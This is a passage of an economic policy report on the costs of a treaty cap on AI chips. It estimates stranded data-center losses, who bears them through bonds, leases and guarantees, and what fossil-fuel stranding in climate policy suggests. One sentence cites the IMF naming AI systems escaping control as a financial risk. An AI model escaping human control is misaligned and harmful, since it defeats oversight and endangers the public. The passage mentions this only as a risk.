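The loss on a typical large campus depends heavily on when the cap arrives. *Methodology*, from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI data centers by satellite, puts the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. Servers and networks account for $26 billion of that, and construction, land and utility works for $12 billion. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) gives estimates of $35 billion from the broker Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia. Wccftech's *Foxconn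 Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports the manufacturer Foxconn's estimate for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The example below uses Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion and assumes a worldwide cap. It sets aside $1 billion of the construction money for land and utility works and splits the other $11 billion using Turner & Townsend's percentages, which gives $1.0 billion for the shell, $8.9 billion for cooling and electrical equipment, and $1.1 billion for the contractor's site costs and fees. The payment timing, exit fees and resale prices are invented for illustration.

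| Stage when the cap arrives ($ billions) | Spent | Cost of exiting contracts | Resale and other uses | Loss | Loss as share of $38 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and power signed | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2% |
| Shell built | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 11% |
| Chips installed | 38.0 | 0.6 | 7.1 | 31.5 | 83% |

When the company has only signed for land and power, its largest cost is leaving the power contract. The table uses an assumed fee of $0.6 billion, about one year's electricity for the site at the prices and usage in Epoch AI's annual cost model. Once the shell is standing, the company has also ordered its cooling and electrical equipment, and it pays 20 percent of the equipment's price to cancel those orders. It recovers $0.7 billion from the land and grid connection and $0.2 billion from the shell.

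Once the chips are in place, the company has spent all the money for the project. It can sell the cooling and electrical equipment for 40 percent of its cost, but the servers and network for only 10 percent. The loss is $31.5 billion, almost eight times as large as when the shell was finished. Under national caps, the loss would fall to $21.1 billion if the company could sell the servers and network abroad for half their cost.

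Suppliers usually deliver chips near the end of construction, so a company with enough warning could stop before the largest expense, unless it had already committed to buying the chips. If it stopped at the shell stage but still had to accept and pay for all $26 billion of servers and network equipment, and again recovered 10 percent, it would lose $27.4 billion instead of $4.0 billion. A company with several campuses might avoid part of this loss by sending the new chips to another site and retiring old ones there.

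The potential loss shrinks each year after the campus opens. If the servers last six years and the facility lasts 15, about $28 billion of the original cost would still be unused after two years, before subtracting any resale value.

### The cost of a delay

A temporary cap would do less damage than a permanent one. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a year late would cost their 100-megawatt site $543 million, or about 5.5 percent of its life-cycle value. A three-month delay would cost $178 million and an eighteen-month delay $877 million. They say the economics of a one-gigawatt site are similar, which would imply a loss of roughly $5.4 billion for a year's delay.

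Most of this loss comes from delay. The site still earns its income, but later, and the model discounts future money at about 6 percent a year. Receiving $10 billion one year late lowers its present value by about $570 million, which is close to the model's result. Little money sits idle, because the company also buys its chips later.

A delay would cost more if the chips had already arrived. At full capacity, the site would initially earn nearly $200 million a month, but less as newer chips came onto the market, so chips that spent their first year in a warehouse would miss their most profitable period. The H100 that Zeoli describes earned almost a third of its expected six-year earnings in its first year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect this risk to grow as companies sign longer contracts with fixed delivery dates.

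The model covers delays caused by slow permits and power connections, after which the site runs normally. Under a cap with no end date, the income might never arrive, so 5.5 percent would be far too low an estimate of the loss in value.

### Gains from scarcity

A cap would also make some companies richer. If it kept new chips off the market, users would compete for the existing ones and bid up the price of renting them. The extra income this brings the chips' owners is called scarcity rent.

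Its size depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly users respond to price. With an elasticity of 0.8, a 1 percent rise in price reduces the amount of computing that users want by about 0.8 percent. If the elasticity is the same at every price, then:

New price ÷ old price = (old quantity ÷ new quantity)^(1 ÷ elasticity)

Suppose 100 units of computing are running today and, without a cap, companies would expand to 150 units, each renting for 1. If a cap holds supply at 100, a demand elasticity of 0.8 implies that the rental price rises to 1.5^1.25, or about 1.66. The elasticities in the table are illustrative.

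| Elasticity of demand | Rise in rental price | Total revenue (150 without the cap) | Change for owners of the existing 100 | Revenue lost on the other 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 66% | 166 | +66 | −50 |
| 1.0 | 50% | 150 | +50 | −50 |
| 1.5 | 31% | 131 | +31 | −50 |

Owners of the existing chips gain in every case, and users pay for that gain. Total revenue rises when the elasticity of demand is below 1 and falls when it is above 1. With an elasticity of 0.8, users spend 166 on 100 units instead of 150 on 150 units.

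A cap that lowers the industry's revenue may still raise its profit if announced before construction, because the industry avoids the cost of building and running the missing units. With an elasticity of 1.5, the industry loses 19 in revenue. If the 50 missing units would have cost 30 to build and run, its profit rises by 11. If they are already built, the industry saves little more than the electricity, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues put at less than 10 percent of revenue for American AI data centers. That would save at most 5, so profit would fall by at least 14.

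If a company owns both running chips and unfinished projects, its gains on the chips can offset its losses on the projects. If the chips would have earned $10 billion a year without a cap, a 31 percent rise in rents would bring in another $3.1 billion a year. In about sixteen months, that would cover the $4.0 billion loss on a campus stopped at the shell stage.

Recent prices suggest that shortages raise rents, even for older chips. According to Zeoli, the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, as customers bought up the available capacity. No cap was involved, and demand may have grown at the same time, so these prices are not enough to estimate the elasticity.

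The arithmetic holds only if the cap is binding. If demand collapsed and companies would have stopped at 100 units anyway, the cap would create no scarcity rent. Prices would also rise less if users could switch to exempt consumer chips or countries outside the agreement, or if better algorithms let them do the same work with less hardware. The longer the cap lasted, the more time users would have to make these changes, so the gain could shrink.

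Governments could also take the gain away from the owners. If they held rental prices at the old level, the users who got computing time would keep the benefit, and others would wait or go without. If they auctioned permits to run chips, much of the scarcity rent would go to the treasury.

Owners could even earn less from chips they were still allowed to run if the agreement also banned profitable uses. Suppose users want 150 units at the current rent, and a treaty bans the training of large models, which accounts for 40 percent of that demand. Users would then want only 90 units at the same rent, fewer than the 100 already running. With a demand elasticity of 0.8, the rent would fall by 12 percent, and the owners would earn 88 instead of 100.

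## Who would bear the losses?

In the earlier example, a cap that shut down a finished one-gigawatt campus would destroy about $31.5 billion. The company that uses the campus might not bear all of that loss, because it may rent the building from a landlord who borrowed from an investment fund that manages teachers' pension money. Each contract between these parties either passes the loss on or stops it. The loss usually ends up with a company rich enough to pay, or with an investor who has no claim on anyone else.

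### How companies borrow for data centers

The simplest method is to issue a corporate bond, a loan that investors can trade. The borrower owes the money whatever happens to a particular data center. If Alphabet abandoned one campus, it could still pay its bondholders out of its advertising income. The Bank of England estimates that the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centers, are on course to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

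Private credit consists of loans that investment funds, rather than banks, make directly to companies. The funds raise much of their money from insurers and pension plans. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* cites Morgan Stanley figures that put the need for outside financing at $1.5 trillion between 2025 and 2028, including $800 billion from private credit. AI's share of private credit rose from 9 percent in 2024 to 34 percent in 2025, according to an OECD estimate in the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*.

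Much of this lending goes to special-purpose companies, which a technology company and an investment fund set up to own a single site. The new company borrows money, builds the data center, leases it to the technology company and repays its lenders from the rent. The technology company does not record the loan as its own debt. If the rent stops, the lenders can normally claim only the site and whatever guarantees they negotiated.

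Meta used this structure in 2025 for Hyperion, its Louisiana campus, keeping 20 percent of the venture while the investment firm Blue Owl took 80 percent. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Financing the AI Infrastructure Boom* puts the financing at about $27 billion of loans, from lenders including Pimco and BlackRock, and $3 billion of Blue Owl's own money. Meta's lease runs for only four years at a time, according to *GPU infrastructure* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Clifford Chance. Meta could therefore leave fairly soon after a cap took effect. But it promised to compensate investors, by up to $28 billion, if the site's value falls below an agreed level. If that level were $20 billion and a cap cut the site's value to $5 billion, Meta would owe $15 billion. Whether the guarantee covers a fall in value caused by a new law depends on its wording.

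Lenders also make loans secured by the chips. In 2024, CoreWeave arranged to borrow $7.5 billion at an average interest rate of about 11 percent, pledging its chips and customer contracts as security. Most long-term AI debt has so far paid for buildings, because bond investors like to lend for more than ten years and chips do not last that long. That may change, since JPMorgan expects AI chips to require over $2 trillion of funding in the next five years.

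### The rich company and the smaller cloud company

Many of these losses would end up with the shareholders of hyperscalers that have plenty of cash. A hyperscaler's leases, supply agreements and guarantees let other companies pass losses to it, and its shareholders can't pass them on to anyone else. The hyperscaler could recover some of the money by charging customers more to use the chips it was still allowed to run.

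Oracle would find losses harder to absorb than richer hyperscalers would. By late 2025, it had more than $130 billion of debt and $248 billion of new lease commitments, and it was relying on a $300 billion contract with one customer, OpenAI. If a cap stopped Oracle from supplying that computing, it would lose the income but could still owe the rent. Even the richer companies have less spare cash than they used to. Alphabet raised almost $85 billion by selling new shares in the second quarter of 2026.

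A smaller cloud company would run out of money much sooner. In a hypothetical case, one buys $10 billion of chips with $7.5 billion in loans and $2.5 billion from shareholders. It still owes $6 billion when a cap forces it to switch off all the chips. If the chips sell for 10 percent of their cost, the lenders recover $1 billion and lose $5 billion, and the shareholders lose their entire investment.

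Lenders rely on customers' promises to pay cloud companies for computing for several years, often whether or not they use it. But Clifford Chance notes that a customer may have the right not to pay if the service falls short, and a cloud company that had to switch off its chips under a cap could not provide any service. The promises could therefore fail to protect lenders under a cap, although they would protect them in an ordinary market crash, when the company could keep its chips running and demand payment from any customer that was still solvent.

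Most data-center loan agreements contain cross-default clauses, under which a default on one of a company's loans counts as a default on others. A cloud company that lost one site might therefore have to repay the loans on all its sites early, and might be unable to pay its landlords.

Chip manufacturers could also bear some of the loss. Clifford Chance reports that they sometimes guarantee part of the payments on rented chips, to help their customers borrow. A manufacturer could therefore lose money on a chip years after being paid in full for it.

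### The landlord with one tenant

TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner, borrowed $3.2 billion in 2025 to build a data center in upstate New York. At 7.75 percent, it owes about $248 million a year in interest. Its income from the site depends on one tenant, the cloud company Fluidstack, which signed ten-year leases.

If a cap left Fluidstack unable to run its chips, TeraWulf would first demand that Fluidstack keep paying rent. Commercial tenants usually owe rent even when their business fails, although some leases excuse a tenant whose intended use becomes illegal. If Fluidstack went bankrupt, Google would have to pay a termination fee or take over the leases. Google received the right to buy up to 14 percent of TeraWulf in return for this guarantee, and that right would lose value if TeraWulf's shares fell.

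TeraWulf's bondholders are therefore relying largely on Google's guarantee. Without such a guarantee, the landlord's shareholders would lose their money first, and the bondholders would be left with a specialized building. Even a good guarantee might cover only the current leases. A landlord that needs 20 years of rent to recover its costs but has a tenant for only ten would bear the risk for the remaining ten.

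### The chipmaker and its suppliers

A chipmaker's losses would depend largely on whether the treaty bans the delivery of chips, which would probably release customers from paying, or only their use, which probably would not. For example, a chipmaker might have taken $50 billion of orders for AI chips and promised its suppliers $30 billion for the parts. Under a ban on delivery, it would lose the $50 billion but would still have to pay for any parts orders it couldn't cancel, because its suppliers could still legally make the parts. Under a ban on use, it could probably collect the full $50 billion, leaving its customers to bear the loss.

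A fixed stock cap would threaten a chipmaker's future sales as well as its existing orders, because customers would buy new chips mainly to replace old ones. If a country had 10 million H100-equivalents, each lasting five years, it would need about 2 million replacements a year. A manufacturer that had built factories to supply 8 million a year would lose three quarters of its expected sales for as long as the cap lasted.

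Many of those factories are in Taiwan, where TSMC makes the processors, and South Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix make memory. Long-term supply agreements like Alphabet's would protect these companies for a few years, as long as they could still deliver. Advance payments would also help, unless the contract required a refund. Once the agreements ended, the companies could switch some production lines to chips for phones and ordinary computers, but those markets would probably not need so much extra capacity.

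South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand could suffer some of the largest losses if the United States and China negotiated a cap on AI chips without them. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has raised its growth forecasts for all four because they supply AI hardware, according to *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026). South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80 percent higher than a year earlier, according to *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (凤凰网, 2026).

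### Lenders and pension savers

Banks have lent little to AI companies directly. A February 2026 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, cited by Quinn Emanuel, found that AI-related industries accounted for an average of 0.8 percent of banks' assets. But banks also lend to private credit funds, and large American life insurers have nearly $1 trillion in private credit of all kinds.

These investors take losses first, which protects the banks. If a fund makes $10 billion of loans using $7 billion from investors and $3 billion from a bank, the bank loses money only if losses on the loans exceed $7 billion.

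Those investors include state pension plans in New York and Pennsylvania, which put money into the $7 billion Blue Owl fund that Quinn Emanuel links to Hyperion and several Oracle sites. Retired teachers and police officers with guaranteed pensions would normally still receive them, and the state would have to cover any shortfall with higher contributions, which come partly from taxpayers. Workers with individual retirement accounts have no such guarantee.

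Most savers have far more at stake in the stock market. AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and the S&P 500 makes up about half the value of the world's shares. A fund that tracks the world market therefore has roughly a quarter of its money in AI companies. Someone with $100,000 in such a fund would lose about $10,000 if the shares of those companies fell by 40 percent and all other shares held steady.

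### Could the losses threaten the wider economy?

In its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England warned that the financing of AI was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". An example of circular financing is Nvidia's investment in OpenAI, which uses Nvidia's chips. The Bank thinks these links make it more likely that trouble in one market will spread to others. It expects AI companies to need more financing in 2027.

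The Bank also estimates that hyperscalers' debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), these other commitments include leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities. Like the companies' own totals, this figure is not an estimate of the losses a cap would cause.

No central bank has published a stress test of a cap on chips. The closest substitute is a scenario in the Bank of England's July report, in which investors lose faith in AI's profits. American share prices fall by 45 percent over six quarters, and the extra interest that companies pay over what governments pay rises by 3.5 percentage points. British GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points. Expensive credit causes about half of that fall, and lower share prices cause about 36 percent. British banks had already passed stress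 tests that covered a downturn of this size.

The IMF's worst scenario for AI is also a loss of confidence, in which American investment and Asian exports fall and stock markets plunge. 凤凰网 reports that world growth in 2028 would be up to 1.3 percentage points lower, and that the IMF does not present this as a forecast. For comparison, the IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.1 percent in 2026. 中财网's *IMF预警AI泡沫破裂风险 全球增长前景蒙上阴影* (2026) gives the effect on the level of output instead, which by 2028 would be 1.1 percent lower worldwide and 1.8 percent lower in the United States.

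Recent events also suggest that markets can absorb large losses. In one week of November 2026, Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion in value, though they later recovered part of it, and the effect on other markets was limited. A cap that closed ten finished one-gigawatt campuses would destroy about $315 billion at the earlier estimate of $31.5 billion each, less than a tenth as much. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) suggests that banks have no material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets, although trouble at other financial firms could spread to them.

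That comparison understates one risk, because losses on debt are more dangerous than losses of the same size on shares. A shareholder whose shares fall is poorer but does not have to repay anyone, whereas a company that cannot repay its loans may go bankrupt and stop paying others. The debt is also growing fast. AI companies made up 1 percent of an index of riskier American corporate bonds at the end of 2025, but accounted for 41 percent of new borrowing in that market in the first half of 2026, excluding bonds that replaced old debt.

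A cap would also reduce spending directly. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that American spending on data centers and related infrastructure will average 3.6 percent of GDP a year through 2032. A cap that cut this by a third would remove spending worth 1.2 percent of GDP each year. American output would fall by less at first, because many of the chips come from abroad, but lost wages and orders at home would reduce other spending.

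A cap that blocked only uncontracted projects would probably lower share prices and slow construction but cause few defaults, since the chips that lenders have financed would keep running and might earn more. A sudden cap that switched off those chips could bankrupt several borrowers at once, which would be much closer to the Bank's scenario. Having no cap also carries financial risks. The IMF notes that AI systems escaping control, or a devastating cyberattack using AI, could destroy investors' confidence.

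### Electricity customers

Households can end up paying for a canceled data center even if they never invested in it. When a regulated utility builds a power line, it recovers the cost, plus a profit, from its customers over several decades. The utility may have expected a new data center to pay much of that. If the data center never opens, regulators generally let the utility charge its other customers instead, as long as the decision to build the line was reasonable at the time.

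Some states now try to prevent this with large-load tariffs, special rules for customers that use enormous amounts of power. The Ohio rule mentioned earlier, which the state's regulator approved for the utility AEP Ohio in July 2025, is one example. It sets an exit fee and an eight-year commitment, which begins after a period of up to four years for demand to build up. Data centers must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, and their owners must show that they can afford the payments.

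A hypothetical example shows how far such a tariff protects other customers. A utility builds lines for a campus and recovers $60 million a year for 40 years. The campus signs a 12-year contract on Ohio's terms, but a cap closes it after six years.

| Period after the closure | Campus pays per year | Other customers pay per year | Cost to each of 1 million other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tariff, all 34 remaining years | $0 | $60 million | $60 |
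| With the tariff, first 6 years | $51 million | $9 million | $9 |
| With the tariff, next 28 years | $0 | $60 million | $60 |

Over the 34 years, the tariff saves the other customers $306 million out of about $2 billion, or 15 percent. They would lose much less if a factory or another data center took over the capacity, which might well happen after an ordinary bankruptcy. A cap would make a replacement harder to find, because it would close or cancel many data centers in the same region at once. The tariff is also worth little if the data center's owner is a special-purpose company with no other assets, unless the utility has required a deposit or a guarantee from the owner's parent company.

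AEP Ohio delivers electricity but does not own the power plants, so its tariff does not cover their cost. Private investors own many of the plants in Ohio and would bear much of the loss if demand were lower than they expected. In states where the utility also builds the plants, its customers could be left paying for a gas plant with decades of life remaining.

But a cap could also lower some bills. Data centers compete with everyone else for electricity, so wholesale prices should fall if data centers use less. A household might pay more for power lines and less for the power itself. Which effect was larger would depend on how much the local utility had already built.

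### Host towns and construction workers

Local governments that host data centers collect property tax on the buildings and, in many places, on the servers. A hypothetical county that taxes $10 billion of such property at 1 percent receives $100 million a year. If a cap made the property 80 percent less valuable, the county would eventually lose $80 million a year. If it had borrowed to build schools because it expected that income, it would have to raise other taxes or cut services. A county that had granted the developer a long tax exemption would lose less because it was already collecting little.

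When a cap stops a project before it opens, the town loses income it expected but had not yet received. It may also have already paid for roads and water pipes, and nobody owes it a refund unless it negotiated one.

Construction workers would lose their jobs sooner than the people who run data centers. A large campus can employ thousands of electricians, pipefitters and other workers during construction, but needs far fewer people once it opens. Even a cap that let all chips already in use keep running would end much of this work. Some of the workers could find jobs building power lines or factories, but those who had moved to a remote site for a job lasting several years might have to move again.

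Local governments and construction workers have much less money at stake than the hyperscalers, but they may have more influence over politicians. They have no way to offset their losses, unlike a technology company that loses one campus and can make up part of the loss on its other chips. Their losses are also concentrated in particular electoral districts, where a mayor and a construction union can make a more sympathetic case against a cap than a trillion-dollar company can.

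## What have stranded assets done to climate policy?

Owners of coal mines, oil fields and power plants have faced the threat of stranding for more than a decade. Economists have estimated how much these owners could lose and modeled how the prospect of losses affects government policy. There is less evidence that this prospect has changed actual policies. Some of the findings apply to AI chips, but for others the opposite holds, mainly because climate policy makes fossil fuels less valuable while a cap could make chips in operation more valuable.

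### How much could fossil-fuel owners lose?

The simplest measure of the conflict is how much fuel must stay in the ground. To have at least an even chance of keeping warming below 2°C, the world could emit about 1,100 billion tons of carbon dioxide between 2011 and 2050. Burning all known coal, oil and gas reserves would release about three times as much. In *The geographical distribution of fossil fuels unused when limiting global warming*, McGlade and Ekins (2015) used a model of the energy system to identify the reserves that it would make most economic sense to leave unused. According to PRI, a network of investors, they found that a third of the oil, half of the gas and more than 80 percent of the coal must stay unused until at least 2050. Widespread carbon capture from 2025 would barely change the result. These shares don't measure what owners would lose, since coal that nobody planned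 to mine before 2050 is worth little today.

*Macroeconomic impact of stranded fossil-fuel assets* (Mercure, Pollitt and colleagues, 2018) estimates the losses by comparing two futures. In one, demand for fossil fuels follows the projections of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which influence what investors expect. In the other, governments hold warming below 2°C, and the lowest-cost producers keep pumping to sell their oil while they can. Fossil-fuel assets would lose about $12 trillion by 2035, or $4 trillion in present value at a discount rate of 10 percent. When the paper replaces the IEA's projections with its own forecast, in which clean technology keeps spreading without new policies, the present value of the loss falls to $3 trillion. Owners would lose the other $1 trillion to better technology even without new climate policy.

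World output would change by less than 1 percent. Importers such as China and the European Union would spend less on foreign fuel, and their gains would largely offset the losses of exporters such as Russia, Canada and the United States.

In *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies* (2022), Semieniuk, Holden and colleagues traced losses on oil and gas assets to their final owners. They estimated the profits of 43,439 production sites under investors' presumed expectations, and again under the net-zero pledges of the European Union and East Asian countries. Profits over 15 years were $1.4 trillion lower in present value under the pledges. They traced each loss from the country where the site lies to the oil company's headquarters, then to its corporate shareholders, and finally to the governments and individuals who own those shareholders.

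Countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, bear 39 percent of the losses by location but about 56 percent by final ownership. Britain's losses are nine times as large when counted by company headquarters as when counted by oil field. Governments bear about a third of the total. The losses would exceed the equity of 239 companies. Lost revenue, which pays workers and suppliers as well as owners, is about four times the lost profit.

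*Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimates the future emissions of existing equipment. If the power plants, factories, vehicles and boilers of 2018 kept running as such equipment had in the past, they would emit another 658 billion tons of carbon dioxide. Proposed power plants would add 188 billion. For a 50 to 66 percent chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C, the world could emit only 420 to 580 billion tons. To stay within that limit, owners would have to retire some equipment early or fit it with carbon capture, even if nobody built another plant. A comparable limit on AI chips would be one set below the stock already installed.

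This result depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts. Tong and colleagues assume that power plants last 40 years, and a five-year change in lifetimes moves the total by 70 to 100 billion tons. *Current fossil fuel infrastructure does not yet commit us to 1.5 °C* reaches a more hopeful conclusion, estimating a 64 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C if owners retired carbon-intensive equipment at the end of its design life, starting in late 2018.

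More recent estimates count different assets. *Concentration of asset owners exposed to power sector stranded assets* (von Dulong, 2023) counts only the construction costs that power-plant owners have not recovered when their plants must close. Bloomberg Law's *Investors Risk $2.3 Trillion of Stranded Fossil Fuel Assets* (2025) reports an estimate by a British investors' association and the research group Transition Risk Exeter that also covers coal, oil and gas reserves. According to Professional Pensions, the two groups compared projected production through 2040 with the demand that would remain under climate policies and targets. The figure was $1.4 trillion five years earlier, according to Energy Voice. If that was the estimate by Semieniuk and colleagues, which covered only oil and gas production, some of the increase comes from counting more assets.

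IAMC's *A MIT study estimates potential losses by 2050 amid low-carbon energy transition* gives separate figures for losses on unused fuel and on coal plants. The website Tocco summarizes a study of 16,438 fossil-fueled generators, in which carbon prices consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C add $18.9 trillion to operators' costs. The study assumes that electricity customers pay 90 percent of this, leaving owners with $1.9 trillion. If customers paid 80 percent, the owners' losses would double.

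| Source | What it counts | Loss ($ trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Von Dulong | Unrecovered construction costs of power plants | Over 0.5 |
| Semieniuk and colleagues | Lost profits from oil and gas production | 1.4 |
| Tocco | Carbon costs that power plants cannot pass on | 1.9 |
| Bloomberg Law | Fossil-fuel reserves, infrastructure and investments | 2.3 |
| Mercure and colleagues | Lost value of fossil-fuel assets | 1 to 4 |
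| IAMC, coal plants | Stranded coal power generation | 1.3 to 2.3 |
| IAMC, fuel | All fossil-fuel output forgone through 2050 | 21.5 to 30.6 |

The largest estimate of stranded fossil-fuel assets is about 60 times the smallest. Counting the full value of fuel output as a loss exaggerates the harm, because producers must pay to extract the fuel and their profit is far smaller. AI companies could exaggerate their losses in the same way by counting all the revenue they would have earned from forbidden chips.

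### How valuable assets change policy

In 2000, Gregory Unruh introduced the term "carbon lock-in" for the way fossil-fuel technology and the institutions around it reinforce each other. Gasoline cars, for example, bring filling stations, mechanics and suburbs, which make it harder to live without a gasoline car. *Shipping and the Paris climate agreement* applies the term to long-lived equipment, which commits an industry to future emissions.

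Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Thomas Hale (2021) describe climate politics as a conflict between owners of assets threatened by climate policy, such as oil fields and coal plants, and owners of assets threatened by climate change, such as coastal homes, farms and fisheries. As the threats grow, both groups have more reason to fight, because some of them could lose everything. The balance of power can also shift. An oil company whose reserves lose half their value has less money for lobbying, and a homeowner whose street floods every year has a stronger reason to vote for climate policy.

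The model in Kalkuhl, Steckel and Edenhofer (2020), in *All or nothing*, suggests that governments may be unable to sustain a moderate carbon tax. Their government cares about tax revenue and the profits of influential groups, and it cannot bind itself to keep a promise. The argument runs as follows, with invented numbers:

1. The government announces a carbon tax that will cost a new power plant $20 million over its life. The plant costs $100 million to build and will earn $130 million before the tax, so its owner expects a profit of $10 million.
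2. The owner builds the plant. The $100 million is now sunk.
3. The government has a reason to break its promise. If it mainly wants revenue, it can raise the tax to $120 million, and the owner will keep running the plant because earning $10 million is better than earning nothing. If it mainly wants to please the owner, it can abolish the tax.
4. Other investors learn to expect this. If they expect the higher tax, they build nothing. If they expect the government to give way, they build more plants than the announced tax would justify, and the government then gives way.

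The only policies that survive are no tax at all and a tax so high that nobody builds. Neither strands any assets, because investors have predicted the policy correctly. The threat of stranding may therefore have shaped a policy even when no plant has been stranded.

In the model, the lobbying power of those who own land and fossil-fuel deposits decides which outcome prevails, and that of energy companies does not. MCC's *Landowners play a decisive role in the success of climate policy* (2019), a press release from the researchers' institute, explains that wind turbines, solar plants and bioenergy crops need a lot of land and so raise rents. Owners and energy companies probably differ because an energy company can avoid a loss by not building, whereas the owner of a coal deposit already has it and cannot turn it into something else.

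Expectations of weak policy can also be self-fulfilling when there are many investors. Suppose a government is willing to close ten new plants but not a hundred, because closing a hundred would cause blackouts. Each investor is then safe if enough others build. In *Climate Policy Shouldn't Ignore Asset Stranding*, von Dulong, Gard-Murray and colleagues warn that firms expecting weak policy have a reason to invest in more fossil-fuel equipment, which makes it harder to tighten policy later. They surveyed four leading journals from 2017 to 2020 and found that much of the research on climate economics ignored stranding.

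Real investors cannot predict policy perfectly. *Climate Policies, Investments, and the Role of Elections* (Hagen and Kollenbach, 2025) reproduces the all-or-nothing result when investors know who will win the next election. But an unexpected win by the party that favors a higher carbon tax strands some fossil-fuel plants. A government can also influence its successor by subsidizing clean power plants, since the next government's best policy depends on which plants it inherits.

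### Rules for new equipment

A government can avoid much of this conflict by regulating only what companies build next. *Transition to Clean Capital, Irreversible Investment and Stranded Assets* (Rozenberg, Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte, 2014) models an economy in which owners cannot convert polluting equipment after buying it. A carbon price can make existing plants unprofitable, so that their owners run them less or close them early, whereas an emissions standard for new plants lets the old ones run until they wear out. A version of the paper published in 2020 concludes that such standards strand fewer assets but cost society more overall.

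The extra cost arises because the government gives up some cheap ways to cut emissions. Suppose it wants to cut 10 million tons a year. Idling old plants would avoid 4 million tons at $20 a ton, and building cleaner new ones would avoid any amount at $50 a ton. A carbon price would lead to both kinds of cuts, for a total of $380 million. A rule that covered only new plants would make the whole cut at $50 a ton, for $500 million, but the owners of the old plants would lose nothing.

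In their survey *Stranded Assets*, von Dulong and colleagues recommend banning new fossil-intensive investment and encouraging clean alternatives, partly because these policies may meet less resistance than a carbon price. MCC adds that a tax on carbon-intensive investments is less vulnerable to policy reversals than a tax on emissions. However, if Tong and colleagues are right about existing equipment, rules for new plants alone would come too late to meet the 1.5°C goal.

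### Have owners weakened climate policy?

In 2015, Germany's government proposed a levy on emissions from old coal plants. After owners, unions and coal regions protested, it dropped the levy and instead paid owners to retire some plants. *Climate Policy, Stranded Assets, and Investors' Expectations* (2019) studies how the market value of energy utilities changed as a German coal proposal developed. It finds that investors took the risk of stranding seriously but expected the owners to be compensated. Investors therefore expected some of the policy's cost to fall on taxpayers or electricity customers instead of shareholders.

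American utilities also seem to oppose climate policy less when they have fewer plants to lose. In California and Massachusetts, investor-owned utilities no longer own fossil-fuel plants. According to the review *Climate policy conflict in the U.S. states*, policies that pay such utilities to promote energy efficiency can neutralize their opposition to economy-wide emissions cuts. But both states are also strongly Democratic, and climate policy is popular there. Even in such states, utilities oppose net metering, which credits customers for electricity from their own solar panels. Net metering mainly threatens a utility's sales, so companies evidently resist climate policy for reasons other than stranded plants.

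In *The political economy of asset ownership*, Fliegel, Hagen and Stomper (2026) test how owners respond when they suddenly expect weaker climate policy. They treat Donald Trump's 2016 victory as a surprise because betting markets had given Hillary Clinton an 82 percent chance of winning. They compare changes in the United States with changes elsewhere, using about 2 million yearly observations of individual power plants. After the election, companies built more fossil-fuel plants in the United States than the comparison predicts, as the model of Kalkuhl and colleagues implies. Foreign owners also became 6.7 percentage points more likely to sell an American plant to an American buyer.

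That shift could strengthen resistance to later climate policy, since domestic owners probably have more influence in Washington than foreign ones. Fliegel and colleagues do not test whether domestic owners used that influence. Owners also retired more coal plants after the election than the comparison would predict, so not every change favored fossil fuels.

Von Dulong argues that owners can coordinate resistance to climate policy more easily when a few of them bear most of the risk. Resistance might therefore be stronger in India, where a single company, NTPC, owns most of the power plants at risk, than in the United States, where owners share the risk more evenly. When she traces plants to their ultimate owners, much of the worldwide loss falls on the governments of China, India, South Korea and Indonesia, which also negotiate climate agreements. Among exposed owners, those with more to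 lose also tend to own more clean power, which may soften their opposition. But most owners in her data have either plants at risk or clean ones, not both. She identifies owners with a reason to resist but doesn't measure whether they did.

Some owners fail to stop a climate policy, and others have little investment left to protect. Britain closed its last coal power plant in 2024. Most British coal plants were decades old when they shut, so their owners had long since recovered the cost of building them. Companies with similar losses can also differ in when those losses come and how much of the plants' cost they have recovered by then. The American companies Vistra and Duke Energy each face about $1.5 billion of stranded gas plants in von Dulong's scenario. Most of Vistra's plants close between 2035 and 2045, when the company has recovered more than 85 percent of the cost of much of the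 affected capacity. Duke's main losses come around 2025, on plants for which it has recovered less than 75 percent of the cost.

Financial markets have also withstood shocks from climate policy so far. IIIEE, an environmental institute at Lund University in Sweden, reports that the Paris Agreement and Joe Biden's election significantly affected fossil-fuel companies' share prices, but not by enough to suggest a financial collapse.

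Stranded assets are therefore one of several plausible reasons for weak climate policy. Voters dislike expensive energy, and each country would like others to cut emissions first. Another obstacle, according to Hagen and Jaakkola in *The Interplay Between Expectations and Climate Policy*, is that the costs come now and the benefits much later. The eventual winners could in principle repay the losers, but today's government cannot commit its successors to making that happen.

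### AI chips wear out sooner

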